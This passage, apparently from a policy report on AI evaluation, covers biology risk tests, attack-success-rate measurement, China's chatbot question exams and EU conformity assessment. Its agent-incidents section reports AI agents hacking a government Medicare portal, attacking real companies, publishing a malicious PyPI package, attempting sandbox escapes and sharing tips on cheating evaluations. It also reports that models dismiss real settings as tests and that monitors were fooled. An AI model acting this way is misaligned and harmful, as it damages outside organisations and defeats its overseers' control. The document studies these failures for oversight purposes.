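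Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, and he thinks Anthropic's process gets most decisions right. But he describes it as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes", and he wants to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold. His deeper worry is that somebody will eventually find a way to make up for the models' weaknesses, which would be a step change. "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance," he writes. The worry is reasonable because a verdict based on weaknesses assumes that users can't work around them, and the testers had only hours to try. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he supported that earlier model's release but thought the process was "breaking down".

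Anthropic's practice suggests a partial answer to the risk that tests miss a step change in ability. The company restricted dual-use biology research without waiting for a model to cross CB-2, and it gave Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 the same expanded safeguards as Fable 5. Most users would therefore still face those filters if the tests missed such a change. But the filters would have to contain an ability that nobody had measured, and approved users of Mythos work with looser ones.

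More frequent testing might help, but the exercises with people are slow and expensive to repeat. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, points out how much Anthropic depends on these exercises. The newest automated test for CB-2 that its reviewers knew of, an RNA sequence design task, dates from May 2026.

### A trial with 153 novices

Expert ratings and participants' guesses are weak substitutes for comparing people who have a model with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either mid-2025 AI models or only the internet, on tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. About 5% of the AI group and nearly 7% of the internet-only group completed the core set of tasks, which was not a significant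 difference.

Those percentages amount to four people in one group and five in the other. With so few finishers, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though not by enough to rule out chance. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help.

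The result also applies only to the models and users tested. Opus 5.5 came out more than a year later, and people have had that year to learn to use chatbots well. If the main obstacle is manual skill, such as keeping cells alive in a dish, better written advice may still not overcome it, but only a new trial with new models could establish that. The participants were novices, so the trial is relevant to CB-1 but does not measure what a model adds to a team of trained scientists, which is the concern of CB-2.

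### When attack success rates can be compared

Once a release depends on safeguards, the company needs to know how often attacks get through them. Red teams usually measure this with an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparing two models' rates often fails to show which model is safer, and they set out two conditions that together make such comparisons meaningful.

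Two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared only if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the rates must estimate things it makes sense to compare. A medical study that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate must accurately measure what it is meant to measure. To meet both conditions, testers have to specify what counts as a harmful answer, what attackers want, and what resources and information attackers have.

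Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer to a certain request each time somebody tries it. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Two testers could therefore correctly report success rates of 1% and 63% for the same attack on the same model, one measuring success per attempt and the other success within 100 attempts. The right figure depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. Somebody who loses their account after ten attempts has about a 10% chance of success, while somebody with many accounts can keep going.

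Published studies have mixed up these two kinds of rate. One compared a new attack, which succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, with an older one that succeeded on 31%. But the new attack got 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one for judgement, while the older attack got only one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues then put 160 harmful requests from another study to a small version of Meta's Llama 2 model without using any attack. They made each request 50 times, with the randomness of the model's answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. The most successful of the 17 attacks in that other study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

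The success rate per attempt and the success rate after many attempts can't always be converted into each other. The 63% figure assumes that every request has the same 1% chance of being answered on each attempt. A model that always answers one request in 100 and never answers the other 99 also averages 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts at each request, the attacker still has answers to only 1% of them. Others can therefore make the conversion only if the tester publishes the results for each request and the number of attempts.

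Errors in judging the answers can also distort the comparison. The judge is usually another AI model, which misses some harmful answers and flags some harmless ones. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of harmful answers it catches) × α + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time about each. The measured rate can still be 46% for one model and 60% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes about them. This happened in one study, where two judges often mistook a safe type of response peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. The problem gets worse as safeguards improve. If the true rate is 1% and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones,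 the measured rate is nearly 6%, and most of the answers counted as successful attacks are harmless.

Sometimes the requests themselves are harmless. The study just mentioned used 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's rules. The test counts answering the other nine as a failure too, though those answers may simply be useful.

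Red-teaming is still useful for finding faults, because a single working attack proves that a weakness exists, whatever the success rate. Problems arise when a company or a regulator uses success rates to rank models or to show that a safeguard has improved. The same caution applies to the graders' estimates of 15 working days for Mythos 5.2 and 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The higher estimate for Mythos 5.2 reflects a difference between the models only if the tasks, teams and graders were comparable.

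### Threats that the test's authors did not think of

Even a perfectly measured rate covers only the harms included in the test. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the people a test is designed around and the people who will use the system. Gaikwad argues that human red-teamers are still needed, though some people conclude otherwise because automated attackers now find more faults on standard benchmarks. In Gaikwad's view, a program that searches a fixed list of harms more thoroughly still won't notice that one is missing. Someone usually has to know the setting where the missing harm occurs to notice it.

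Developers in older fields have also tested their products in ways that missed how they would fail in use. Cryptographers spent years proving that the mathematics of their codes was sound, but a 1993 survey of fraud at cash machines found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation and human procedures. Makers of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. The devices were accurate for those people, but a 2020 study found that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones.

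For AI, the clearest gap is language. Gaikwad gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 75 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers to the English requests, so testing only in English would have missed the 35 it gave to the 375 translated ones (9.3%).

The experiment is small, and its statistical evidence is weaker than it appears. Gaikwad calculates that chance alone would produce such a difference about once in 800 times, but this treats the 375 translated requests as independent when they are the same 75 in five languages. A small AI model did all the grading, and no native speaker checked the results. Gaikwad also cites a finding of up to 195% more safety failures in other languages than in English, but that figure fails the test of conceptual coherence because it compares long conversations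 in other languages with single questions in English. The evidence that a gap exists is much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of its size.

Developers can close part of this gap by fixing problems that users report. Gaikwad accepts that this works, and notes that in 2023 researchers broke GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time with translated requests. But reports come mostly from places where people complain in English and journalists cover the complaints. A company could get around this by hiring testers from places its benchmarks don't cover. For biological weapons, it could similarly recruit red-teamers who use methods its own specialists would not think of, the kind of surprise Mowshowitz fears.

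### What voluntary testing does well, and what it leaves to the company

Anthropic tested and released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within ten weeks, a pace that few public authorities could match. It could also test versions without safeguards, which outsiders can't do unless the company lets them. It could draw on scarce expertise as well, such as that of Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company that supplied the RNA task and results from 57 skilled people who had attempted it since 2018. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, among the outsiders who tested that model before release. The cards also include unwelcome findings, such as the chemist's score of 0 and the company's doubts about its own DNA test.

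The company also chooses what to test. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself, and it may skip trials of how much a model helps people if it considers the model no more advanced than earlier ones. Anthropic makes the decision, with input from outside evaluators. It also sets its own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the policy changes since the previous report. Such a change can make a threshold stricter, clearer or looser, but the company is changing a standard it has to meet itself.

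Safeguards can also change after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too much legitimate work, but still blocked riskier fields such as virology and toxicology. The cut may well have been a sensible correction.

Outsiders can follow some of these changes by repeating their own tests. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 hazardous and harmless biology prompts that the biosecurity group now regularly runs on models from ten developers. Most results barely changed between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. Such tracking can show that a model's behaviour has changed, but outsiders still depend on the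 company to publish the reason. Anthropic decides how much to disclose, and the public version of its August risk report is redacted.

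## The 2026 agent incidents and behaviour outside the test

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and using websites and other tools with little or no human help. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their agents had broken into the computers of real organisations. The disclosures give unusually detailed evidence of how models behave in situations their developers had not planned for. But all the break-ins happened during training or testing, so they are only indirect evidence of how a released model would behave.

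### The Medicare breach

The Australian case began when OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read parts of the portal's internal files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or deleted anything.

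OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message the following afternoon. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. On 23 September, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the situation "obviously unacceptable" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*).

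In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and said it happened "during internal training and evaluation". It was therefore not a case of a released model passing its tests and then misbehaving with customers. The published timeline covers when OpenAI learned of the breach but not what it had tested the agent for beforehand, so it can't show that an earlier test failed. The breach does show that an agent can hack a government website without being asked to attack anything.

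### Anthropic's four cases

In Anthropic's cases, by contrast, the models had instructions to attack. All four happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic regularly runs such exercises before releasing a model, and an outside company, Irregular, had built these. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error left the connection open. The models had been through safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that protect released versions.

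Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first cases the company found. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name, getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

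In the fourth case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It eventually broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information.

Anthropic found none of this at the time. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began searching its own records. It identified three of the cases on 24 July, contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. It could not immediately reach one organisation, and the other two had not noticed the break-ins. The Opus 4.6 case turned up in August, among records the first search had missed.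 Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

The evidence had therefore been in Anthropic's test records, in one case for about seven months. A capture-the-flag score depends only on whether the model found the flag, so an attack on a stranger's computer along the way doesn't change the score. The company accepts that it and Irregular could have read the transcripts more thoroughly and monitored the runs as they happened.

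Anthropic also audits its models before release for misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developer intends. These audits had found milder versions of the problem. Claude Fable 5, for example, had justified fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. But Anthropic writes that the audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The audits had never included a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope.

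### New tools and settings

Changing a model's tools, permissions or instructions can change how it behaves. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a capture-the-flag test, with the model's cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's own July search found misconduct in 6 of 141,006 runs. The two counts cover different models, tasks and kinds of misconduct, so their ratio means little. But a few dozen runs are enough to find bad behaviour that occurs in one run out of five, if testers choose the right setting.

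Small changes to the text a model sees can change its behaviour. Anthropic tested this by replaying parts of the Opus 4.7 case. Without changes, the model continued to act against the real company about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the company was long established made almost no difference (67%), because the model already accepted that its target was real. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and a forceful note from the person running the exercise reduced it to zero. A tester who routinely includes such a note would see the model behave well but would not learn what it does without the note.

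Anthropic also built simulations based on the incidents and ran them on several models. One was a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Others were coding jobs that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which it runs.

| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action, capture-the-flag | Runs with an attempted sandbox escape |
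|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A model's results in one scenario are a poor guide to its results in the other. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox, yet it did something severely harmful in a third of the capture-the-flag runs. Sonnet 4.6 was the most likely to attempt an escape, but it behaved far better than Mythos 5 in the capture-the-flag runs. In a third simulation, modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, none of Anthropic's released models carried out the attack.

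These percentages don't predict how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. The tests used an automated auditor to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real users give an agent an impossible task with unclear permissions. Anthropic also warns against relying on the exact ranking of the models.

### Changes after the test

A model can also change between testing and release, because developers often test versions that are still in training. To track one of the faults behind the incidents, Anthropic scored models from 1 (best) to 10 on "biased reasoning", the habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way favours continuing the task. Opus 5's median score was 5 early in the last stage of its training and 1 near the end, so a test of the early version would have made the finished model look worse than it was.

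Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practised on tasks that rewarded it for respecting boundaries, for instance by giving up when it was legitimately blocked. The second was trained without those tasks and was penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version behaved slightly worse in tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had previously seen between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so the company released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment.

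Anthropic had tested both versions, but the tests were too coarse to show that the difference between them mattered. The same could happen with an update after release, even if the developer repeats every test.

Developers can also change the safeguards around a model without retraining it, as Anthropic did when it loosened Fable 5's biology filters in August. Safeguards can make a released product safer than the model that testers saw. For example, Fable 5's cyber filters would have blocked the three cases that Anthropic disclosed in July.

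### Evaluation awareness

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good result overstates how safe it is. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In several of the 2026 incidents, models instead mistook the real internet for part of a test and used that to justify behaving worse.

Anthropic tested how well models recognise a real setting by pausing the transcripts of three incidents just before a harmful step and asking nine models whether the systems involved were real. The systems were real, and Mythos 5.1 acknowledged this about 65% of the time on the PyPI transcript and about 79% of the time on the internal research model's transcript. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did so between roughly 0% and 22% of the time on both. Nearly every model answered correctly on the Opus 4.7 transcript, in which the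 original model had already described the company as real.

Each transcript in the experiment contained another model's reasoning, which may have swayed the answers. All the settings were real, so a model that always answered "real" would have got a perfect score without being able to recognise a test. The answers also may not have been frank. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its reply.

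In the capture-the-flag simulation, Mythos 5 described the whole environment as simulated in its written reasoning in 76% of the runs in which it did something severely harmful. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computer systems were real but dismissed the people it encountered as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did severe harm only after stating that the environment was a simulation. The environment was in fact simulated, so these runs can't show whether the models would have held back in a real one. The percentages cover only runs with severe harm, so they don't measure how often Mythos 5 detected the test.

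A model's stated belief may also not drive its behaviour. In July Anthropic attributed the incidents mostly to faulty test infrastructure, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later replayed the PyPI case with stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but mostly continued anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now regrets making strong claims about what the models believed and has given METR wide access to investigate independently.

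Evaluation awareness could therefore bias a test result in either direction. A model might be careful because it suspects testers are watching, or reckless because it assumes nothing in the test is real. Testers can't correct for the bias unless they know which effect is stronger.

### Monitoring and incident reports

One answer to all three problems is to monitor systems in operation and require companies to report what goes wrong. Monitoring covers the tools, settings and model versions people use, including combinations that testers didn't think of. Incident reports can also improve later tests. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted the search that uncovered Anthropic's cases, and Anthropic has since added simulations of such incidents to its standard pre-release testing.

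But reports are only useful if somebody looks for incidents and passes on what they find. A company with no reported incidents may be safe, or it may not have looked for any. Fortune (2026) reports that, in an earlier case, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it to share tips on cheating in their evaluations. OpenAI responded that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents. In early September it promised to share a framework for reporting attacks by escaped agents, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026). Days later, it sent its notice of the Medicare breach to the public tip-off address. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of the cases it revealed in October "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them for months.

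Monitors can also fail. Anthropic ran its monitoring systems on the three cases from July. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the PyPI case, because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A filter made for Anthropic's coding agent would have stopped two of the three. The company's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. But Anthropic built them after the incidents, so their success on these cases is weaker evidence that they would catch an unfamiliar one.

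Reporting works best for harms that people can repair. Even a notice that arrives 83 days late lets an agency close the hole in its website, but it can't make stolen data private again. In the PyPI case, even removal within an hour came too late for 15 systems. If an agent helped somebody release a dangerous pathogen, the first incident report might describe the catastrophe that the system existed to prevent. Live monitors could stop some irreversible harms, but before the model is released, a regulator would need evidence from tests that they work.

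## China's question tests for chatbots

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in China has to ask it at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers have to be free of 31 listed risks. The company reports the result to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Chinese developers know in advance what score they need, whereas Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons contain no number.

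### From assessment to filing number

The duty to assess comes from the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect that August. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies that only develop a model or use it internally. OpenAI was running its agent internally when it broke into Australia's Medicare portal, so a law with this scope would not have applied.

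Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures don't define that phrase, but regulators read it broadly. In 2026 they enforced the assessment rules against a small program inside the WeChat app and two websites that passed users' questions to other companies' models.

The company can assess its own service or hire a third party to do it. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, sets the rules for the assessment. The company's legal representative and the people in charge of the safety and legal parts of the assessment must sign an in-house report. The company submits the report when it files.

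Officials also ask the models questions. Davies (2024), in *Communist AI?*, cites a Financial Times report that these covered sensitive political topics and President Xi Jinping. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, which covers the same report, adds that reviewers examine training data and safety procedures. An employee of one Hangzhou company described months of trial and error.

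The last step is a registration or a filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) notice on recent filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). An app that only calls a model already on file registers with the CAC's local office, while other services need a national filing. The product must then display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

A filing works much like a licence in practice, because regulators can order a service offline if its provider skips the process. The two are formally distinct, and the Interim Measures mention permits separately.

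### Which numbers are binding

The Interim Measures contain no pass mark. The numbers come from TC260-003. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes that document as setting the standard for the Article 17 assessment. A later national standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It kept the main figures but changed the status of several.

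| Requirement | TC260-003 | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of questions for testing answers | At least 2,000 ("should") | At least 2,000 (reference appendix) |
| Sample from that bank | At least 1,000 for each of three checks: by people, by keywords and by a classification model ("shall") | At least 1,000 for each of two checks: by people and by technical tools (reference appendix) |
| Answers free of the 31 risks | At least 90% in each check ("shall") | At least 90% ("shall", main text) |
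| Questions the model should refuse | Refuses at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more ("shall") | Same figures (reference appendix) |
| Questions the model should answer | Refuses at most 5% of a sample of 300 or more ("shall") | Same figures (reference appendix) |

TC260-003 recommends a bank of at least 2,000 questions, but this is a "should" provision, so missing it doesn't affect the overall conclusion. Press accounts often describe a 2,000-question exam, although a company may test on half of its bank. The 5% limit on refusals covers only a separate bank of questions that the model ought to answer, but a Financial Times passage in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* applies it to all the questions put to a model.

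Of the figures in the 2025 standard, only the 90% one is a requirement of the main text. The standard is formally voluntary. PAI's *China GB/T45654-2025 (Generative AI Security Standard)*, an entry in an online register of AI rules, classes it as a "recommended national standard". Its practical force comes from the filing process it is meant to support. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how hard Chinese developers compete and how quickly they release models.

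A company that fails some provisions of TC260-003 is not automatically rejected. It reports that it has "partially met" the requirements and explains how it plans to meet the rest. The document leaves it to the regulator to decide whether that is good enough.

### Thirty-one risks and one score

The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", a heading that covers subversion, separatism and harm to the national image as well as terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or invasion of privacy. The last two, serious inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical advice.

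The bank should have at least 50 questions for each of the first 17 risks and 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870. The 2025 standard also calls for questions in every language the service supports, which could expose the kind of gap that Gaikwad found when translating harmful requests.

The pass mark applies to the total, with no minimum for each risk. If the bank contains 2,000 questions, a risk covered by 50 of them will account for about 25 of the 1,000 in the sample. A model could promote terrorism in all 25 answers and still pass, even with 75 other failures. The score also gives every failure the same weight, whether the answer insults an occupation or encourages an attack.

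### What 900 passes out of 1,000 show

A model that answers 900 of 1,000 sampled questions correctly just meets the 90% pass mark. If the questions are independent, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate runs from 8.2% to 12.0%. The model passes, but its result is about as compatible with a true failure rate just above the 10% limit as with one just below it.

That interval describes how the model would do on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For the bank of 2,000 alone, the interval narrows to roughly 8.7% to 11.3%, because the tester has already seen half the answers. If the bank contained near-duplicate questions, as AdvBench does, the result would be less informative about new questions.

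A model with a true failure rate of 11% would pass about 17% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 9% would fail about 12% of the time. Neither document limits how often a company may draw a new sample. In five independent attempts, the model with the 11% rate would have about a 60% chance of passing at least once.

The refusal tests are less precise because they use smaller samples. A model can make up to 15 mistakes on 300 questions and still pass, and a model that makes exactly 15 could have a true error rate anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

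The permitted failure rate is a bigger problem than sampling error. Passing a test that allows a failure rate of 1 in 10 can't establish that the rate of a grave harm is below 1 in 1,000, however large the sample.

### Politics, weapons and agents

The separate refusal limits exist because a model could otherwise pass by refusing nearly every question. A refusal doesn't incite or defame anybody, so such a model would score well on most of the 31 risks. The questions a model has to answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A developer therefore can't simply block political topics, and the model has to discuss them without, for example, harming the national image.

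A truthful answer that embarrasses the government could therefore count as a failure, just like an answer that promotes violence. Someone who sees only the total can't tell how much of it reflects protection from harm and how much reflects political conformity.

Desmarais (2026), in *China's AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds*, reports on a comparison in PNAS Nexus that found Chinese models were more likely than others to refuse politically charged questions or answer them inaccurately. The test's incentives could explain this pattern, but so could censored training data. The rules also require developers to filter that data. In a manual check of at least 4,000 training items, 96% must be free of illegal or "unhealthy" content.

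The test covers severe misuse much less thoroughly. TC260-003 urges companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to malware and biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test for any of these. The 2025 standard drops the passage. A recipe for a nerve agent might count as endangering someone's health or as content that other laws prohibit, but a company can fill its question bank without including one such question. The output test doesn't require anyone to attack the model's safeguards or to measure whether the model's help would let a novice succeed at the laboratory work.

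The question format doesn't test autonomous action. Reading a model's answers doesn't show a tester whether an agent with internet access would break into a stranger's database. The score also applies to the model's direct output, before further processing, so it doesn't measure the filters, tools and permissions of the finished service. The standard has separate requirements for monitoring inputs and calls for a new in-house assessment after important updates, but it sets no pass mark for how an agent behaves.

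### Filings and enforcement

The registry has grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 national filings by the end of 2025, 446 of them from that year. By 31 October 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China had recorded 1,245 national filings, plus 955 local registrations. The system can work on a large scale, since it handled 497 new national filings in those ten months. Its notice doesn't say how many applicants failed or withdrew, so we can't tell from the growth how demanding the test is.

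Regulators act against companies that skip the security assessment. Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026), a list of ten enforcement cases from September, includes the two websites that relayed questions to other companies' models. Their operator, a company in Jiangsu, had done no assessment, so regulators warned it and ordered it to correct the problem. The company behind the WeChat program had also skipped the assessment and had failed to label AI-generated content, and regulators ordered the program's removal. These cases don't show what happens to a company that completes the assessment and scores 85%.

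In April 2026, regulators began a broader campaign that targeted unfiled models, among other problems. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that they acted against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase and that Huawei's app store began checking for filings. The total also includes products with missing labels, weak content filters and other faults, and Xinhua doesn't say how many lacked a filing.

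The rules are still changing. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, reports that interim measures for human-like AI interaction services took effect in July 2026 and that China's planning agency wants to speed up work on a general AI law. The 2025 standard had already added requirements for models that run on a user's device, such as a keyword filter that works offline.

### Training for the test

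A fixed number is easy to enforce, and even a small company without risk specialists can find out what it has to do. The 5% limit on refusals also discourages companies from making a chatbot safe by having it refuse so often that it becomes useless. The figures are achievable, partly because companies in the industry, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud, helped to draft the 2025 standard.

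The same clarity lets companies train for the test. Woo reported for the Wall Street Journal, in *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test*, that specialised agencies now help developers pass. Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, a summary of that report, compares these agencies to test-preparation services.

In a self-assessment, the developer knows the questions in advance because it compiles the question bank and draws the sample. It also judges the answers. The 2025 standard suggests that developers build a bank of risky questions, use it to optimise the model and then test again. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but neither document requires the company to keep the questions it trained on out of the final test.

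Suppose a model fails 20% of unfamiliar questions but only 2% of those it has practised. Before the test, the company replaces a fifth of its question bank. This is more than the rules require, since they call for monthly updates but set no minimum for how much must change. A sample of 1,000 questions would then produce about 56 failures, well under the limit of 100, so the model would pass even though it fails unfamiliar questions at twice the permitted rate.

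Since each company writes its own questions, a model that scores 95% at one developer may be worse than one that scores 91% at another. Officials could make the scores comparable by using a common set of questions, and could keep developers from training on those questions by keeping them secret and replacing them regularly. The officials' own tests may already do some of this, but the CAC's notice doesn't include scores that would let outsiders check.

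## Conformity assessment of high-risk systems in the European Union

Before a company can sell a tool in the European Union that ranks job applicants, it will have to show that the tool's risks are acceptable and its accuracy is appropriate. The EU's AI Act has no equivalent of China's 90% pass mark, so for most of the uses the Act treats as high-risk, the company that makes the product is the first to decide what "acceptable" and "appropriate" mean for that product.

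### Which systems are high-risk

High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is AI for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III. A law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives examples such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, a category that includes credit scoring. The second is AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. Those products already have their own assessment procedures, and the AI requirements become part of them.

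The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, classifies the system. An Annex III system is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only sorts files into folders. The provider must record its reasons, register the system and show the reasons to national authorities on request. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which means automatically processing their personal data to evaluate them. Ranking applicants would normally count as profiling.

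### From risk management to the CE mark

The provider of a CV-screening tool begins with risk management. It identifies how the tool could harm people, such as by rejecting qualified women more often than qualified men. It then estimates how likely and serious each harm is and takes measures to reduce the risk. It repeats this process throughout the product's life.

The provider must then test the tool before sale. *Article 9*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires the tests to use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the tool's purpose. Setting the thresholds first stops the provider from choosing a standard the tool meets after seeing the results.

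The technical documentation records the tool's design, its training data, the test results and the measures taken to control risk. The provider also needs a quality management system, which is a set of internal procedures for developing, testing and changing its products. The conformity assessment is a check of the documentation and these procedures against the Act's requirements.

If the tool passes, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, keeps it for ten years, registers the tool in an EU database and adds the CE marking, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. The marking is the provider's own statement that the product meets the requirements, and it doesn't mean that a public authority has tested it.

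After selling a high-risk system, the provider must collect information about how it performs and report serious incidents. These include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool can count even if nobody suffers physical harm.

A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If the provider starts selling its CV tool for decisions about promotion or dismissal, it has changed the purpose. If it replaces the language model inside the tool, the need for a new assessment depends on whether it had planned the change and whether the tool still meets the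 requirements. This rule is meant to keep certificates from describing an earlier version of a system, but the provider is the first to judge whether a change is substantial.

### "Acceptable" risk and "appropriate" accuracy

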